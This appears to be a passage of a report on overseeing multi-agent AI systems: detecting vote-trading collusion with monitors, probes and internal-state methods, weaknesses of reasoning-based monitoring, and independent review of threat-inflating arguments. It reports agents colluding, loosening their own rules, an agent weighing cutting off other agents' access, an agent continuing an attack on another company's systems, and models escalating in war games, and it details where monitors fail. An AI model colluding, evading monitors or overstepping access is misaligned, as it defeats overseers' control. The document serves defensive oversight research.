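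When Mohsin and Rahman allowed false alarms in 1% of honest groups, the better of two language models caught 25% of attempts before the vote. At that rate, any F between 18 and 99 would deter the two-plan trade without discouraging the compromise, according to the formula. A program that knew every agent's public position caught only 5%. No F would work at that rate, because F would have to be above 114 to deter the trade and below 99 to preserve the compromise. Honest compromises probably look more like trades than these honest groups did, so the range of F that works would be narrower in practice.

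A flag from even the better monitor should only start an inquiry. If one decision in a hundred involves a trade, and the monitor catches 25% of trades and wrongly flags 1% of other decisions, about four in five of its flags will be false. The overseer can follow up by asking a copy of the module to vote with no favour on offer.

The difference between monitoring before and after the vote suggests waiting between approving a plan and carrying it out, so that the overseer can use the votes as evidence and still cancel the plan. But a vote is informative only if an honest module would rarely cast it. When Mohsin and Rahman repeated the test with agents reviewing code, honest groups also sometimes approved faulty changes, and the rule based on votes caught only 15% of attempts at the same rate of false alarms. Comparing each vote with the module's earlier estimate should work better than looking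 at the vote alone.

#### Messages and actions

*Colosseum* measures messages and actions separately, since agents may discuss a deal they never carry out, or carry one out without discussing it. A language model scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. For actions, the framework calculates each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have gained by acting differently if the other agents' actions had stayed the same. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members.

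*Colosseum* tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. On average, the channel raised the collusion score by 0.51, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the change may be noise. The two measures were not reliably related across the models. An overseer who read only the messages would often have suspected agents that gained nothing.

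GPT-4.1 Mini may be an exception, since its advantage rose by 2.18 in a longer test of 50 paired runs. But the researchers chose that model because it had already shown a large effect. Regret is also easy to calculate in *Colosseum* because every agent's payoff from every possible action is known. A company would have to estimate those payoffs, and whoever makes the estimates could hide a trade by getting them wrong.

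#### Internal states

An operator with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, can look for collusion that never appears in messages. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe (a simple classifier) to tell colluding agents from honest ones by their activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 in the main tests.

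Mohsin and Rahman found a flaw in that result. In the original tests, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had received an instruction to collude, so the probe could score perfectly by recognising the instruction. They added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it. A probe trained by the original method could not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained on both kinds of agent separated them perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text it processed.

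This matters for logrolling because nobody instructs sales and supply to trade; their motive comes from their payoffs. Mohsin and Rahman trained a more relevant probe on agents that all received the same invitation and chose for themselves whether to join. The probe scored 0.73 without the instruction, and with it caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That detection rate would be enough for deterrence, but nobody has tested the probe on vote trades.

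In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for relationships between agents rather than signs of wrongdoing in each one. They measure mutual information, which is how much one agent's internal state reveals about another's. A program then divides the agents where these links are weakest. In their main test, 12 small neural networks learned to coordinate in three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. The method separated the groups cleanly in four of five runs and found all six pairs in every run. When two agents switched groups, it detected the change in all five runs, although the agents' rewards soon returned to normal.

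The most useful result for logrolling is a control test in which Berg and colleagues trained 12 agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time without any connection between them. Methods that looked only at behaviour wrongly identified three coalitions. The internal method correctly found almost no difference between links within groups and links across them (a ratio of 1.01), so it could help an overseer tell a trade from a mistake that several copies share.

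The control worked only because Berg and colleagues gave each agent a different random input while measuring its internal state. When all the agents received the same input, the false coalitions reappeared. Modules that vote on a plan all read the same plan, so to use this method the operator would need to run separate tests that give each module a different input.

The evidence from language models is thinner. Berg and colleagues tested one small model on text about four people, treating its internal states at the four names as if they were agents. When the text assigned people to teams but described them working with people outside their team, the method grouped them by team label. In a composite system, it might detect which department a module belongs to but miss a deal between departments.

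### Visible reasoning as part of the record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can add this text to the record. In the checking game that Luo and colleagues studied, agents wrote private notes after each episode, and these notes helped predict what the agents did next. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first broke it. Agents that had been rejecting unverified work accepted it in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note, and 11.4% after other notes.

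Training can weaken the connection between an agent's notes and its later behavior. In Luo and colleagues' runs, some untrained agents wrote a note loosening a rule after being told that a rejection was wrong. They broke the rule in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for agents trained with PROVE that wrote such notes in the same situation. An overseer who had learned to interpret the untrained agents' notes would have raised many false alarms about the trained ones.

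The text is also becoming a less reliable guide in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

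If a module's written reasoning doesn't mention a deal, that is only weak evidence that no deal exists, partly because models can now do more without writing out their steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Deciding whether to return another module's vote takes far less thought than either.

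Giving a monitor more text can make it miss more violations. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), describes a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked the records of GPT-6 Astra for violations. The monitor missed 19% of them when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The reasoning may have made the violations seem justified. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots.

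Other research has found cases where reading the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal, so an operator should still keep the reasoning. One monitor could read only the estimates, votes and tool calls, while a second, from a different model family, also reads the reasoning. A convincing explanation from the module should not allow the second monitor to cancel an alarm raised by the first.

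## Independent review of the case for an aggressive plan

A module may vote for a harmful plan without being offered a favour, because it has accepted a false account of what will happen if the plan fails. A bargaining record cannot reveal this, since no deal was made. Suppose the sales module warns that, without its campaign, the rival will take so many customers that the reliability module will lose most of its budget, a loss of 10. The reliability module still expects to lose 8 from the campaign, but it now compares that with losing 10, so its estimate of the plan rises from −8 to +2. It votes yes, and the plan passes by two votes to one.

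Sales keeps the full 10 this way, instead of the 6 it would keep by trading. If the warning is false, reliability, supply and outsiders lose exactly what they would have lost from the earlier sales plan.

Most of the other countermeasures would miss the problem. A copy of reliability with nothing to trade would read the same warning and so would also vote yes. Its vote would match its recorded estimate, and the log would contain no promise. Even an arbiter could go wrong, since avoiding a loss of 10 raises the plan's total from −7 to +3. The only remedy is to find out whether the warning is true.

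Snyder's account of strategic myths also points to independent review as a remedy. He later defined these myths as claims that would lose credibility under rigorous, disinterested and public evaluation (cited in Kaufmann 2004, *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*). An independent reviewer is a component or person that tests the reasons given for a plan and gains nothing from its adoption.

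### Three groups of myths

Snyder sorts the claims that statesmen used to justify expansion into three groups. One holds that gains and losses accumulate, so an empire must grow or collapse. Britain feared a French dam on the Nile in 1898 for this reason. The dam would ruin Egypt's economy, Egyptians would revolt, Britain would lose the Suez Canal, its navy would lose its route to India, India would mutiny, and the British economy would collapse. If each of these seven steps, counting the dam itself, had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about an 8% chance. A supply module might produce a similar argument that losing one component contract will lead to losing the next, and eventually the whole market.

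Other myths hold that attack has the advantage. Great powers fought repeated, costly and unsuccessful wars in Afghanistan on the theory that defending their empires far forward was cheaper than defending them further back. The same belief supports attacking a competitor before it grows too strong. In a composite system, it might appear as a claim that the first company to promise fast delivery will keep the customers for good, so the company has no time to check whether it can deliver.

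According to the remaining myths, threats make others yield. German naval planners before 1914 argued that Britain would use its fleet to cut off German trade, yet would not seriously resist a German attempt to catch up. Ishiwara Kanji, a Japanese staff officer who helped instigate the occupation of Manchuria, thought American greed made war with the United States inevitable, but he also counted on the Americans to stand by while Japan seized the resources it would need to fight them. A sales module makes the same mistake if it describes a rival as relentless but assumes the rival will not respond to the campaign.

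Each group distorts a different part of the estimate. The belief that one setback will lead to a series of others exaggerates what the company loses by refusing a plan. The belief that attacking is the best strategy undervalues waiting and defence, and the belief that threats work leaves out the risk of retaliation.

### A review procedure

The reviewer's task is to replace a general warning with figures that could turn out to be wrong. Let p be the chance that reliability loses 10 if the modules refuse the campaign, and r the chance that it loses 10 even if the campaign goes ahead. Ignoring everyone else's losses, reliability should vote yes only if

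10(p − r) > 8

A real danger is therefore not enough to justify a yes vote. Even if the loss is certain without the campaign, reliability should vote no if the campaign would still leave a 30% chance of it, because the plan is then worth only 7 to reliability and costs 8.

The table shows how a reviewer might examine the warning.

| Step | Applied to the sales plan |
|---|---|
| State the claim as a prediction | Without the campaign, there is a 90% chance that the rival takes 15% of the company's customers by 30 June |
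| Name what would refute it | The rival adds no delivery capacity by 30 April |
| Compare it with past claims | Of 20 similar warnings about plans the modules refused, 5 came true |
| Cost the defensive alternative | Better terms for existing customers would cost reliability 2 and cut the risk to 30% |
| Look for contradictions | The forecast assumes that the rival will attack at any cost but ignore the campaign |

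The sponsor should say what evidence would refute its case before anyone looks for it, so that it can't reinterpret whatever the reviewer finds. In September 2002, President Bush warned that the first certain sign that Iraq had a nuclear weapon might be its use. No inspection could count against that claim, although inspections could test more specific claims about factories and equipment.

In the example, the record of past warnings suggests a risk of 25%, not 90%. At 25%, Reliability's expected loss from refusing is 2.5, well below the 8 it would lose from the campaign. The record should come from refused plans because adopted plans provide little evidence of whether a warning was true. If the company runs the campaign and keeps its customers, sales can credit the campaign whether or not the rival was ever going to attack. A system that adopts every plan backed by a warning therefore never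 learns which warnings were false. The reviewer can partly solve this by asking for short-term predictions that do not depend on the plan, such as whether the rival will hire drivers next month.

A defensive alternative can be better even when the warning is accurate. If the risk is 90%, doing nothing reduces expected reliability by 9. The campaign reduces it by 8 if it removes the risk entirely. Offering existing customers better terms reduces it by only 5, from a direct loss of 2 and an expected loss of 3. Snyder found that advocates of expansion typically underrated such defensive measures and exaggerated the benefits of attack.

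The reviewer should examine forecasts about the plan as closely as forecasts about the danger. Kaufmann notes that before the Iraq war, US officials promised a short and cheap occupation, and that this promise went almost unchallenged while critics argued about weapons.

Kaufmann also gives four signs that someone is inflating a threat, which can help a reviewer who has little direct evidence:

- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible.
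- The sponsor assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with each other.
- It accepts weak evidence for the threat but demands strong evidence against it.
- Its reasoning is circular, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from its weapons.

The second sign is easy to quantify. If honest estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, five estimates will all be too high only one time in 32. A sponsor whose last five forecasts all overstated the danger may have been unlucky, but the reviewer has good reason to check the sixth.

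### Who reviews, what they see and whether they can delay

The sponsor should not choose the reviewer or be able to replace one who disagrees. If each reviewer independently accepts a false claim 20% of the time, a sponsor who consults five and reports only the most favourable review has a 67% chance of finding at least one who accepts it. The operator should therefore assign reviewers before they form a view and keep every review on record.

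Reviewers need the original evidence rather than a summary, along with any objections the sponsor received while preparing the plan. Every module should be able to send evidence directly to the reviewers. Reviewers do not need to know how the modules intend to vote. It also helps if they estimate the danger from the raw data before reading the sponsor's argument, so that the sponsor's estimate does not anchor theirs.

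Each supporter should record its own reason for backing the plan before it confers with the others. Paul Wolfowitz, then US deputy secretary of defense, said of the case for invading Iraq that officials had "settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on", which was weapons of mass destruction. When supporters have different private reasons and share only the public one, they may have chosen the public one to hold the coalition together. The reviewer should then ask which supporters would still back the plan if that reason proved false.

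A reviewer needs the power to delay a plan, but not necessarily to refuse it, because the modules and the arbiter can decide once they have the review. Without a delay, they would vote based on the sponsor's account before reading the criticism.

Delaying a plan to review it is often worthwhile. If there is a 75% chance that the warning is true and the campaign would prevent the loss, adopting the plan at once is worth −7 + 7.5 = 0.5 to everyone together. A perfect review would approve the plan only if the warning was true, in which case the plan is worth 3, so the average would be 2.25. Even if the delay reduced that by 1, the result would be 1.25. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller, but even a plan that is probably justified can be worth checking.

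Sponsors will say there is no time for a review. This claim often rests only on the myth that attack has the advantage, so the sponsor should have to estimate the harm each day of delay would do. The operator can set a deadline for the reviewer. If the reviewer misses it, an irreversible plan should go to the arbiter with a note that nobody has tested the case for it.

### The marketplace of ideas

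An operator might hope that debate among the modules would make a reviewer unnecessary. Political scientists call the equivalent hope for democracies the marketplace of ideas, in which bad arguments for war should lose to better ones in open debate. Kaufmann notes that Snyder claims only that democracies correct their mistakes quickly, not that they avoid them.

More debate can spread myths. Snyder and Ballentine (1996), in *Nationalism and the Marketplace of Ideas*, argue that unconditional free speech often makes nationalist conflict more likely in newly democratising countries. Politicians there can still control much of the supply of information, different groups follow different media, and few institutions can hold speakers to the facts. A marketplace of ideas needs rules and competent referees, as a market for goods does. A composite system has similar weaknesses when each module sees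 only its own data and depends on a plan's sponsor for information about the rest.

*Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on threat inflation in US foreign policy, links this failure to interests that are diffuse. American power spreads the costs of ambitious policies so thinly that few people have a reason to expose a false claim. The concentrated groups that benefit from these policies exaggerate threats to promote themselves.

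#### The case for invading Iraq

Kaufmann's study of the 2002 and 2003 debate over Iraq describes how the marketplace of ideas can fail in a mature democracy. Before then, the main policy question was whether the United States could contain Iraqi aggression in the region, and most experts thought it could. The Bush administration instead asked whether Saddam Hussein would attack Americans directly. An October 2002 intelligence estimate concluded that he was unlikely to do so without provocation, but many supporters of containment came to support a preventive war.

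Kaufmann explains this with a result from the theory of voting. A faction that keeps losing on one issue can win by raising the importance of a second issue that divides its opponents. Similarly, after losing a vote on its campaign as a way to grow, the sales module could present the same campaign as essential to the company's survival. The reviewer should ask what has changed since the modules refused the campaign, and the old objections should stay attached to the plan.

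Control of information also mattered. In October 2002 the administration published part of the intelligence estimate but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. For example, the State Department's intelligence bureau had concluded that some aluminium tubes central to the nuclear case were not meant for nuclear use. The administration also bought and relied on information from Iraqi exiles who stood to gain from Hussein's overthrow. When analysts at two intelligence agencies called these sources unreliable, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld set up the Office of Special Plans, a separate unit willing to validate their claims.

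Outside critics had little effect. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and none questioned the claims about Hussein's intentions or a nuclear threat. In a study of two weeks of television news before the war, over half of the 393 sources quoted were US officials, and only 4% were Americans who expressed scepticism. Support for an invasion rose from about 50% in August 2002 to 66% in March 2003.

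Few Americans changed their minds about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction after the failure to find them. Before the war, 55% to 69% believed Iraq had such weapons. A year after the invasion, 57% still believed it had had them. This is a strong reason to hold the review before the vote, when the modules have not yet acted on the claim.

One case cannot establish how often debate fails, as Kaufmann acknowledges, and the shock of the September 11 attacks made this one unusual. His explanation is also disputed. *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005) presents his and Ronald Krebs's competing accounts of the part the marketplace of ideas played. But the evidence about hidden dissents and a hand-picked assessor does not depend on which account is right, and an operator who controls a system's records can easily prevent both.

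### When the reviewers inflate the threat

A review can also make an exaggerated threat look more credible. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved an experiment in which outside panels, known as Team B, reassessed the agency's intelligence on the Soviet Union. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, chaired the best-known panel, which dealt with Soviet strategic aims. Most of its members already believed the CIA was underestimating the Soviet threat.

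The panel was independent of the CIA but not of the argument it had been asked to judge. *Killing Détente* (1998), Anne Hessing Cahn's history of the episode, reports that the panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had a new system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that such a system might already be in secret use. The panel also estimated that the Soviets could have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235.

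Critics of the CIA had good reason to want a second opinion, since US estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles. The mistake was to choose reviewers who were likely to err in one direction, without also asking people with the opposite view. An operator who thinks a reviewer is too cautious should test both the reviewer and its proposed replacement on old cases with known results.

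#### Devil's advocates

An organisation can assign someone to argue against a plan, whatever that person thinks of it. This is better than having no critic. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments on devil's advocacy found that people made better decisions after reading a devil's advocate's critique than after reading only an expert's recommendation.

Real disagreement seems to work better than an assigned devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who sincerely held a minority view stimulated better thinking in a group than someone playing the part. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported that real disagreement among members reduced bias in a group's search for information more than a devil's advocate did. People may discount objections they know someone has been told to make.

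Language models may not respond to role-playing as people do, so the comparison needs testing. For now, an operator should prefer reviewers whose disagreement comes from different data. Before the sales module's warning, the reliability module had a real reason to oppose the campaign, and it probably has more information than any assigned critic about what late deliveries would cost. The operator could have it record its objections before it receives the warning.

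### What experiments with AI reviewers have found

Shen and colleagues found that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents, although they had expected additional agents to catch one another's mistakes. In their software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Having a reviewer may even have made the other agents less careful, because each could assume that ethics was another agent's job.

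In the consultancy, criticism sometimes changed the wording of a proposal but not its substance. When the client was the bank that profited from extended loans, a single agent refused and proposed an alternative, which received 7 out of 7 for ethics. A team of agents recommended focusing on low-income postcodes. When some members raised ethical concerns, the team added a plan to document business reasons in case regulators objected, and its proposal scored 2.5. A reviewer who objects to an action should therefore check whether the sponsor changed it or only added a caveat.

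Shen and colleagues also report that simple forms of added review did not close the ethics gap. They give no figures or description of those tests, so the result does not show which kinds of review fail. Their observations of reviewers suggest that the instruction matters, because an agent told to approve a piece of code has a much narrower task than one told to find evidence against a claim.

#### Lying sources and hidden facts

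Anthropic tested whether agents could recognise an unreliable source. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as choosing between routes, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict other reports, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed at about 85%.

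Overlap between sources makes the task possible. One of Anthropic's benchmarks was a simple rule of ignoring a scout once two others have contradicted it. A reviewer can apply that rule only if it has several sources for the same fact and the sponsor does not control them all. For the sales plan, the reviewer might compare the sales module's forecast with customer cancellations, the rival's published prices and the reliability module's delivery records.

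A second experiment tested whether groups would use a fact that only one member knew. Four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that everybody knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to individual members showed that the other was better. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models chose it only 17–36% of the time, which is below chance because the shared facts were misleading.

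Yet a single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups failed because they decided without all the facts, not because the models could not understand them. An operator should therefore collect each module's evidence separately and give all of it to the reviewer. A summary of the modules' discussion would tend to leave out the facts that matter most, such as one module's data that contradicts the warning.

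Making a reviewer generally more suspicious would help it resist the lying scout but make it more likely to ignore the lone agent with a decisive fact. Anthropic notes that courts handle this by discounting testimony from interested parties while protecting a lone witness. A reviewer could similarly give little weight to the sponsor's unsupported forecast but investigate any specific fact that a module offers against its own interest or against the majority.

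#### Debate

In AI safety research, debate usually means that two models argue for opposite answers in front of a less informed judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed for the judge that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate.

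Discussion without a judge has a poorer record. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li found that majority voting among several models accounted for most of the improvement that researchers had credited to discussion. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that discussion sometimes lowered accuracy, as models gave up correct answers to agree with the other models.

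Conformity may have wider effects in large groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina et al., 2026) simulated the spread of opinions and found that conformity can drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse the models' biases, and that the effect does not change steadily with group size. Adding reviewers to a discussion therefore does not reliably improve it.

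These results support having a critic and the sponsor debate before a judge who can check their evidence, rather than having everybody try to agree. Applying results about stories to company plans is a large step, however, because a story contains the answer to a question about it, whereas no document contains the rival's future behaviour. Debate can expose a false quotation or a contradiction, but an honest and well-argued forecast can still be wrong.

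#### Correlated errors among judges

A panel of reviewers is useful only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose that 20% of warnings are true, and that a reviewer judges both true and false ones correctly 80% of the time. It will then accept 16 true warnings and 16 false ones in every 100, so a warning that it accepts has only an even chance of being true. In the example, the sales plan is worth adopting only if that chance exceeds 70%, because

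−7 + 10p > 0

when p is above 0.7. Acceptance by a second, fully independent reviewer would raise the chance to 80%, enough to justify the plan. If the second reviewer always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 50%.

Language models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

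Using a different model family for the review, as Anderson recommends for monitors, should therefore help less than one would expect from the number of developers. It would be better to measure how often reviewers make the same mistakes. The operator can test candidate reviewers on old warnings, some of them false, and pick reviewers that rarely accept the same false ones. A person with direct knowledge of the market, or a simple statistical forecast, may add more than a third language model.

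### The reasons models give for escalation

Models that advise on conflicts sometimes use arguments that resemble Snyder's myths. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries, each run by a language model. All five models they tested escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. The models' stated reasons included deterrence and the advantages of striking first.

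Those models are now old, but newer ones have also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, contrary to the myth about threats.

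A game about a nuclear crisis encourages dramatic moves, and the models may have been playing the leaders they had read about, so their behaviour is not good evidence of how they would act in business. Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting the same program is closer to ordinary work. One agent, running on Mythos Preview, considered cutting off the others' access. It recognised that this was very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed it against an endless fight that would make the system unusable. It did not consider a truce, which agents in many other runs achieved. A reviewer who asked about the drawbacks of the defensive alternative would have noticed this omission.

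Agents also treat one another's behaviour as a reason to act the same way. Anderson reports that an OpenAI agent justified continuing the attack on Hugging Face's systems with the words "peers doing it". A reviewer should trace such a reason back to its source. If ten modules support a plan because each has seen others support it, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what the first module had.

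The reviewer doesn't need to know a module's motives, and can't establish them by reading its written reasons, which may not be what caused its decision. A claim that the rival will yield to a threat is true or false regardless of why the module made it, so the reviewer follows the same procedure even if the module sincerely believes the claim.

### Justified plans and biased reviewers

Some threats are real. In 1938 Britain and France underestimated Hitler, and a reviewer who treated every warning about him as a myth would have made the same mistake. Realists would add that a state cannot wait for proof when a mistake could destroy it. In the two-plan example, if the warning has an 80% chance of being true and no defensive alternative is available, the sales plan is worth +1 to everyone combined, despite the harm to outsiders, so rejecting it would be an error.

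The reviewer should hold arguments for caution to the same standard as arguments for aggression. If a module opposes the campaign on the grounds that the rival is harmless, the reviewer should ask what would refute that prediction and how often similar assurances have proved right. Snyder's theory gives a reason to look especially hard at claims that benefit their sponsor, but those claims may still be true.

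Reviewers can also be biased. As with the arbiter, the operator should reward them for accuracy, not for approving or rejecting plans. One method is to have the reviewer give a probability and score it by the squared error:

(f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and on average a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes.

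The score detects bias only slowly. If 30% of warnings come true, a reviewer who always gives them a 30% chance has an average score of 0.21, while one who always says 10% scores 0.25. With a few dozen cases, luck could easily hide that difference, although the second reviewer is understating the danger by two thirds. The operator can speed up the test by using old cases if the reviewer has not seen how they ended.

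Copying a model also allows a test that would be impractical with a human panel. The operator can show one copy of the reviewer the case for the company's campaign against the rival, and show another copy the same evidence with the firms' names swapped. If the reviewer calls the campaign a reasonable precaution when the company proposes it but an unprovoked attack when the rival does, it is applying the double standard that Kaufmann lists as a sign of threat inflation.
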